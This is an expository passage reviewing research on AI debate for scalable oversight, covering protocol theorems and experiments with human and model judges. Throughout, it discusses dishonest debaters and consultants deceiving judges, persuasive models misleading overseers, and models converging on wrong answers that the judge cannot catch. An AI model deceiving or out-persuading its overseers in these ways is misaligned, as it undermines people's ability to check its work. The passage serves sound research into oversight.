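|---|---|---|---|
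| 99 of 99 | 50 | 51% | 1 in 8 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 1 in 770 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |

With three levels there are 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom. If the developer sets the limit on sensitivity at 4, Bob catches a false claim at least once in 4³ = 64 debates on average. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie. After about 300 debates on the same claim, each ending in one human judgment, Bob has a 99% chance of having caught the claim if it is false.

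The limit also rules out Alice's argument that RSA-2048 is prime. If she divides the possible factors into 99 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor, being wrong about one range makes the whole claim false, so its sensitivity is 99. If she splits the range in two each time, the sensitivity is only 2, but she would need about a thousand rounds to reach a single number, far more than the rules would allow.

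Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee: a lying Alice earns less on average over a collection of questions, but may still do well on a particular one. Li and colleagues improve on this with a worst-case guarantee. On every false claim, Bob's chance of catching Alice is at least 1 in ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels.

The second improvement makes the two players' strategies less dependent on each other. Prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, chooses the best reply. Alice leads. For each Alice there is a Bob who holds her to a low payoff, but the same Bob might do badly against a different Alice. Since Alice keeps changing during training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. A dominant strategy, by contrast, does at least as well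 as any other whatever the opponent does. In the new protocol, Bob follows the same instructions against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against every Bob. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they ran no experiments.

Even so, the training signal is weak. In the example with a limit of 4 and three levels, a liar could win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest Alice would win all 64. A developer would have to run many debates for a model to learn from that difference. But the signal would be much weaker if the protocol checked random sub-claims with no limit on sensitivity, since a single lie among 970,299 might never come up. The protocol can also penalize honest debaters, as prover-estimator debate did. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, Alice loses if she says so.

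Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the tree of sub-claims has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments to be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. For 99% reliability with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 63 judgments. The bound holds even if the judge can see the whole tree and Bob is honest and helps. It assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

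This bound counts the human judgments that Bob predicts for himself as well as those the human makes. Doubly-efficient debate therefore does not break it, even though the human may answer only one question. To name a faulty step among 970,299, Bob may have to predict the human's verdict on all of them.

### What the theorems assume about human judgment

All three protocols treat human judgment as a black box. The debaters and the judge can put a small question to it and get an answer, but they can't see how the answer was reached. Li and colleagues think that any protocol for less stable arguments would have to relax this assumption. In complexity theory, much stronger proofs are possible when the verifier's program can be inspected, but using the same methods here would mean reading the code of human judgment, which they consider implausible.

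The debaters also have access to the black box, which in practice means that a model can predict what a human would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this may overestimate models, and asked whether approximate predictions would be enough. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues dropped the assumption, so their debaters have to learn what the judge accepts from successive verdicts. They also doubt that complexity theory captures the advantage an AI system would have over people. They think this advantage is likely to come more from facts the system has learned about the world than from raw computing power.

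A learning problem's debate learning dimension, d (not the number of levels here), measures its difficulty. It is the smallest number of wrong answers that cooperating debaters can be sure not to exceed when the judge never errs and the debaters don't use randomness. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d on some problems, and a randomised strategy can always keep the expected number below 16 × k × d. In ordinary online learning, the learner is told the answer after each attempt. If k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes about k mistakes plus a term that matters less and less over time, so its error rate settles at the error rate of the answers it is given. In a debate, the learner sees only verdicts, and its error rate may remain several times the judge's.

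The sensitivity-based protocol is also less decisive with a fallible judge. In the example with a limit of 4 and three levels, suppose that 2% of the human verdicts are wrong at random. An honest Alice now loses 2% of her debates. A liar who would lose 1 in 64 debates (about 1.6%) with a perfect judge now loses about 3.5%. A single loss no longer proves that Alice lied, and the developer needs many more debates to tell a 2% loss rate from a 3.5% one.

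More debates help only if the errors are random. Suppose the human trusts any paper with a large sample, even when its methods are bad. Alice can then support a false claim with such papers, and the human will approve whichever one Bob picks. The 2023 work left open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong about some set of questions, and in July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues were still asking for protocols that reduce systematic human error. The theorems don't capture this problem because their model defines the correct answer by the human's verdict on a final question, so Alice's claim about the papers would count as true.

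## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

To measure whether debate helps a judge, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but that the judge can't answer alone. Most early experiments in language took such questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). People who had read the whole text wrote and checked the questions. People with plenty of time reached 93.5%, but readers under a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions, so skimming isn't enough.

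In the usual design, two debaters read a story, typically old science fiction, that the judge has not read. The experimenters keep two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. Each debater has to defend one. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quote. The main results date from 2022 to early 2024, and the models are now several generations old.

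### What the hidden story stands in for

Hiding the story from the judge creates a gap in knowledge between people, or models, of equal ability. The judge has to depend on the debaters, because reasoning alone can't reveal what happens in an unread story, and general knowledge rarely helps with fiction. A person supervising a model that knows far more than they do would be in a similar position.

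But the judge lacks only information. Once a debater quotes the decisive sentence, the judge can understand it as well as the debater does. A person supervising a model with superior reasoning, by contrast, might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the argument. The design also leaves out the expert intuition that judges couldn't check in the physics debates. And the gap in information shrinks as the debaters quote more of the story. Bowman pointed out that in a long enough debate, they would end up quoting all of it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the core difficulty in studying debate is simulating the gap in ability between people and superhuman AI.

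### Two null results

The earliest of these experiments limited the judges' time with the story rather than hiding it completely. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers, who argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and supported it with one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 online workers judged the answers, with 90 seconds per question and access to the story throughout. In some rounds they also saw the excerpts, and in others both the excerpts and the arguments.

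Workers answered more accurately when they were given the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not help further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both the excerpts and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

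Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had responded to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a rebuttal to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. The 16 judges were the better half of a group of 32. With the story and excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also read the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure lowered the error rates to 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either incentive.

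In both experiments, the comparison group had the story and well-chosen excerpts. The results are therefore evidence that written arguments add little to the excerpts, but they don't show how debate would affect a judge who had only the arguments.

### Human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for an assigned answer that was correct half the time and had twice the space per turn.

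The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50–50 at once scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. The rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence, and makes them pay a little for each extra round.

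Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful official answers. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%.

Consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Judges also caused some errors by stopping after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

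The ten-point advantage is less certain than it looks. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, so the two conditions had different mixes of participants. The advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only barely after adjusting for who was judging (p = 0.049).

The judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident in a debate, they were right 88% of the time. In consultancy they usually picked the right answer, but their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had said 50–50 at the start. In debates they averaged −0.89. Bowman, who worked on the study, found the 84% accuracy reassuring but also worrying, because judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions after months of practice.

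Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Consultancy did well partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

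### Model debaters and verified quotations

A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for debate with models as debaters. Their debates lasted three rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. Debates and consultancies were each limited to 900 words in total.

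Debaters marked their quotations, and a program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, though model judges sometimes believed unverified ones. A verified label guarantees that the words are in the story, but a debater can still quote them out of context. Without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way to tell.

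The main test with human judges used 21 people and 47 questions. The table gives the accuracy of these judges and of a language model in the same role.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% accuracy for humans without help was measured on a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over no help is approximate. The 89% is the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' readers on the hard part of QuALITY, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do somewhat better on the more carefully filtered questions in their study. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same 47 questions.

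Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds, but their confidence helped indicate which verdicts were correct. In debates without this questioning, discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In their main method, best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N versions of its next argument. A second model, which hasn't read the story, plays the part of the judge and estimates how likely each version is to win. The debater uses the version with the highest estimate, so the method works without anyone knowing the correct answer. The strongest debaters used 16 versions, and 32 brought no further gain. Another method, in which a model criticised a draft and the debater revised it, worked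 less well.

To measure persuasiveness, they held a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models, with another model as judge. Each debater argued both sides of every question, so it could not get a high rating just by being given the true answers. The ratings used the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated D points above an opponent should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

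of their games. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling was 141 points above Claude 2.1 without it, so it should win about 69% of their debates.

The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped both debaters, but it helped the one with the correct answer more. The trend held for three model judges. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selecting for persuasiveness improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest already defend the truth well, so their lies have more room to improve. In debate, an equally improved opponent can answer those lies by quoting the passages that contradict them, but a consultant has no opponent.

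The evidence is thinner for human judges. They were less accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters than with GPT-4 models. But the two weaker debaters gave very similar results even though their ratings were 139 points apart, so people and models seem to find different things persuasive. In preliminary rounds with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in debates without questions was already between 86% and 92%, and the first of those rounds used no best-of-N sampling. Stronger models apparently helped human judges, but it is unclear how much selecting persuasive arguments helped them.

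Picking the best of 16 arguments is also mild pressure compared with the later training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used the same reading test. Models that have learned to tend towards honesty may be easier opponents than a model that deceives on purpose.

### Better judgment or better evidence?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge who hasn't read the story will do better with any method that supplies the relevant sentence, even if the judge is no better at telling good arguments from bad. They note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking claims.

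In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments gave the dishonest debater a way to mislead the judge. Model judges also did best after one or two rounds, and a third did not help. Of 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. When people misjudged a debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of cases. These results count against the reason *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) gives for still using hidden stories, which is that they force the judge to rely solely on the quality of the arguments.

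The objection also explains why the early null results and the later successes don't conflict. Parrish and colleagues gave excerpts to their comparison group and found that arguments added nothing. In the later experiments, the comparison groups had either no excerpts or only those that one consultant chose to reveal.

However, the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for two debaters combined, but the consultants' judges still did worse. The opponent in a debate helped by picking lines that the other side would have left out. The honest player in the 2018 pixel game did much the same by choosing which pixels to reveal. Selecting evidence this way is useful in itself when there is too much for a supervisor to read, as with the library documentation in the code review. But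 neither team compared debate with a neutral search tool, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit requires an opponent.

We can learn little from these experiments about arguments that are hard to follow even when the judge can see all the evidence. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but a few lines of text are often enough to refute a false claim about a short story and seldom enough to refute one in physics.

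Before Khan and colleagues chose to hide stories from the judge, they tested debates in which nothing was hidden. On nine of ten standard tests, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, gained nothing from judging debates between copies of GPT-4. The judges could ignore the debate and rely on what they already knew, and debaters defending a false answer often conceded. Later tests, beginning with *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), returned to tasks in which the judge can see all the material.

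## Experiments in which the judge can inspect the answer

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate has to make up for the judge's lack of skill rather than a lack of information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared judges with and without this access on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, as in the QuALITY experiments. In the other six, which ranged from school mathematics and logic to graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge and the debaters had the same material.

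Each question came with one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not reliably beat the judge answering alone. When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though judges did even better when they were given the text instead.

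On the five text-only datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than alone (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference. Gemma 7B was less accurate with debate, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro when the debaters were copies of itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Based on those two judges, debate had a small benefit or none.

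Neither cutting debates from three rounds to one nor letting debaters pick the best of four arguments had a significant effect. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to lower accuracy, perhaps because weak judges preferred their own reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy when the text was hidden from the judge, but there was little sign of this when it wasn't. The benefit of persuasive debaters that Khan and colleagues reported may therefore not extend far beyond stories the judge can't read.

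Kenton, Siegel and colleagues remained optimistic. They thought debate might show a benefit if models had some practice at judging, since developers train them to answer questions but seldom to judge debates.

### The dispute over baselines

They also warned that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. In assigned consultancy, which Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had used, the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant will be right on half of the questions, however much the consultant knows.

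*Open consultancy* lets the model recommend the answer it thinks is right, as it normally would in practice. On the text-only sets with nothing hidden, the consultant model's own answer was right 84% of the time, so the same gullible judge would score 84%. The choice of baseline also matters outside this experiment, because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

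Yet a judge that always agrees is useless for training, since it rewards every answer. The judges in open consultancy came close to this, believing the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared them with judges in *open debate*, where one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it. These judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and with hidden texts it was lower. Whether open debate is better for training therefore depends on how much worse it is to reward a wrong answer than to withhold reward from a right one.

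Assigned consultancy is still useful, because a model that prefers right answers today might not do so after training. In the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one commenter proposed training a consultant to be convincing and also very slightly bad, to find out whether its honesty was luck. An easier version would generate eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge found most convincing. The commenter thought this somewhat unrealistic, since it gives the consultant a perfect model of the judge.

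The stricter test is still to compare the judge's verdict with the judge's own answer before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls it essential to account for what judges believed beforehand, because some of them already know the answer.

### A critic that is free to agree

In open debate, the second debater has to attack even a correct answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a May 2026 post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, drops that requirement at Kenton's suggestion. A strong model proposes a solution, and a copy of that model reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and gives its reasons. After some rebuttals, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy by the proposer.

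The tasks were programming-competition problems and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce an exact output grid. A program could check every solution. The gap in ability between debater and judge was much wider on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%. On the programming problems, the largest debater solved 74% and its judge solved 65%.

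The results are in macro-F1, a measure that penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. Suppose 70% of the solutions are correct and the judge calls all of them correct. Its accuracy is 70%, although it has caught no errors. For each of the two verdicts, precision is the share of those verdicts that are true, and recall is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that get it. F1 combines them:

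F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the verdict "correct", this judge has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.82. It never gives the verdict "incorrect", so its F1 for that verdict is 0. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 0.41.

The table gives the judges' macro-F1 in four conditions. The mathematics results come from an update in June 2026.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
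|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
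| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pairing and Gemini, and by 15.7 points for Opus. It made no detectable difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pairing, although the tests could have missed a gain of three to five points.

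About half of the gain for the larger Qwen pairing came from instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work out its own check. Without a critic, these instructions led the judge to overrule correct solutions. Under a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose to 0.774 and the debate score rose less, to 0.847, leaving a gain of 7.3 points. When Elasky and colleagues used a judge as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points under the original prompt and a statistically insignificant 1.9 points under the simpler one. The larger judge did better than the smaller one without a critic, so it had less to gain from adding one.

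A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges agree more often. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that randomly guesses "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.40, although both are right half the time. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the larger Qwen pairing on code, this effect could explain only about one of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 7.6 points for Qwen, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

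### When a critique helps

Models are usually better at checking solutions than at finding them, but this doesn't guarantee that a critic will be useful. It was true of the debaters in all five pairings on code and logic, and debate failed in two of them. Elasky and colleagues propose two other conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critique instead of repeating it.

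In one successful case, the task was to build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's code rejected s only if s was less than n. Working alone, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the code. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. With three nodes, the minimum is 5, but the code treated a sum of 3 as possible. The judge derived the limit itself, traced the code on that input, and changed its verdict without having to solve the problem.

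A gpt-oss debate failed even though the critic correctly objected that the proposer's code worked for n ≥ 1 but not for n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks in which it credited the code with a special case for n = 0 that the code did not contain, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

A review of transcripts suggests that this was typical. In the three successful pairings, the judge worked through its own check in at least 91% of its correct verdicts after a debate. For gpt-oss, the figure fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smaller Qwen pairing from 67% to 53%.

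The two conditions plausibly explain the five results, but they are not yet an established rule. Both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one of them holds. The successful judges also appear to have relied heavily on the critic. In the three successful pairings, a judge that had read the critique scored within about three points of the critic's own macro-F1. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must be due to harder problems, since those are the ones a good critic gets wrong, but a judge can apparently also write out a check and still adopt the critic's mistake. Elasky and colleagues think that much of the benefit comes from the critic's ability and that the judge is probably often just rubber-stamping its verdict.

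The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots. A commenter suggested mixing families. The critic might then raise objections that the judge would not have thought of, but the judge might also find them harder to follow.

### Which verdicts changed

On code, adding one critique to the solution lowered the judge's acceptance rate for incorrect solutions by 35.0 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing and by 20.5 points for Gemini. Neither judge's acceptance rate for correct solutions fell. If the verdicts were training rewards, a developer would most want fewer incorrect solutions accepted, because accepting one teaches the model to produce more like it.

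Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many correct solutions when it judged alone. The critique raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points and of incorrect ones by 8.5 points. Elasky and colleagues say that debate mostly stops judges from accepting wrong answers, but that describes Qwen and Gemini better than Opus.

Rebuttals did not help the judge. In the three successful pairings, the verdicts with and without them matched in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help either. When two copies of the larger Qwen model each defended a solution without seeing the other's, the judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller Qwen judge did significantly worse. A developer who only wants a verdict on each solution can save money by using one critique and no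 rebuttals, though rebuttals may still matter if the debaters are being trained.

The critic in these experiments had no reward for winning and could agree at any time. The same commenter said this sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, and that scalable oversight needs tests of the latter. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They plan to train models in a zero-sum game and also in a game where debaters can gain or lose when they disagree, neither gain nor lose when they agree on a right answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one. Their results so far measure the value of a second opinion from a model that is trying to be accurate.

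### Mathematics, and the trouble with answer keys

By June, debate had beaten consultancy in five of eight pairings, including two of the three in mathematics. But the mathematics results look weaker when compared with those of a judge that saw only the solution. For gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone and 0.746 after a full debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate led consultancy by about 15 points but led the solution alone by only about five. Much of debate's apparent benefit arose because the proposer's defence of its own work misled the judge in consultancy. Debate did beat both baselines by a wide margin on the logic puzzles, and on code for the larger Qwen pairing.

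Mathematics is also an awkward test because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. In pilot debates, models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. A critic can then point out a real error in the steps, but a judge that rejects the answer because of it will be marked wrong.

Faulty answer keys caused more serious problems in an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks. Judges accepted 90% of the solutions labelled incorrect after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark. In one task, for example, the instructions defined a date range as including both its first and last days, so 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the correct answer in the benchmark's test was nine. Two debaters answered ten and the judge accepted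 it, but it failed the test. A review found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

The flaws were real, and users of the benchmark had independently reported several of them. However, the researchers tried many sets of tasks before choosing which to include in the paper, dropping some for bad labels and others because the models solved nearly every task. The final selection may therefore have been unusually favourable to debate.

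### Letting the models settle their disagreement first

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves further from adversarial debate. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the premise or step that the disagreement depends on, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

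The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions for which exactly one of the two models started with the right answer. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its original answer. The accuracies below are averages over three sets of questions, two weak judges and both pairs of models.

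| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, no discussion | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, without a judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of questions, judge and models. But debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%, and these judges did better when the two models argued without reading each other's arguments than when they debated.

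Jiang and colleagues intended the judge to verify the models' conclusion, but it seldom overruled them. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The final accuracy is therefore approximately

P(both models end with the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between them. The second term is tiny, so nearly everything depends on which model gives way. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, and 36% of its decisions were moves from the right answer to the wrong one. When both models settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge has almost no chance of noticing.

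The results varied greatly between the two pairs. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 67.6%, slightly above the 64.9% that Kimi scored alone. GPT-4o and Claude averaged 56.5%, well below the 64.4% that Claude scored alone. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points when the judge was weakest, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. The opposing arguments apparently gave stronger judges useful information that was missing once the models had agreed.

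Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, which removes much of the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. They also say that a dishonest model would harm both methods similarly. But in a debate, a dishonest model still faces an opponent that has to keep objecting in front of the judge, whereas in disagreement resolution, if it persuades the other model, the judge has no critic left to hear.

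## Persuasion, prior beliefs and panels of judges

A model that can talk another model into a wrong answer may be able to do the same to a judge. Debate therefore works as supervision only if the correct side is usually more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but those judges had no prior opinion about the stories being debated, which they could not read. On most real questions, a judge starts with some belief, and a debater can also win by style. Models are already very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models out-persuaded world championship debaters and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

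### Why the judge's first answer matters

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes, regardless of how good the reasoning is. A judge with a firm belief may give the same verdict whatever the debaters write.

An experiment that records the judge's answer before and after the debate can measure how often judges change their minds, and in which direction. Let a be the share of judges who are right beforehand, c the chance that a wrong judge switches to the right answer, and h the chance that a right judge switches to the wrong one. The share who are right afterwards is

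a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a fraction a of judges start out right, a fraction h of those switch to the wrong answer after the debate, and a fraction c of the judges who started out wrong switch to the right one. Accuracy after the debate is then a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c, which is higher than a only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a). If 80% of judges start out right, wrong judges must be more than four times as likely to switch as right ones for accuracy to rise. Debate can therefore lower accuracy even when the correct side is more persuasive, because many more judges start out right than wrong.

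### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues measured both kinds of switch in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 extension of a paper accepted at the NeurIPS conference. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on ten topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants first chose between two general claims, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. About half chose the false claim. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, stated their confidence, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the three-round debates.

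In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Its opponent argued that no government can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Judges were instructed not to look anything up, so they had to work out for themselves which debater was inventing things.

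Ninety-two people answered a question before and after judging a debate about it. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), with p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after a debate.

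The samples are so small that chance could easily explain the gap between the two final accuracies, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The switches are stronger evidence. Debate changed the answers of 35% of the judges who were wrong at first and 11% of those who were right. If debate had only made judges unsure and they had started guessing, both groups would have switched equally often.

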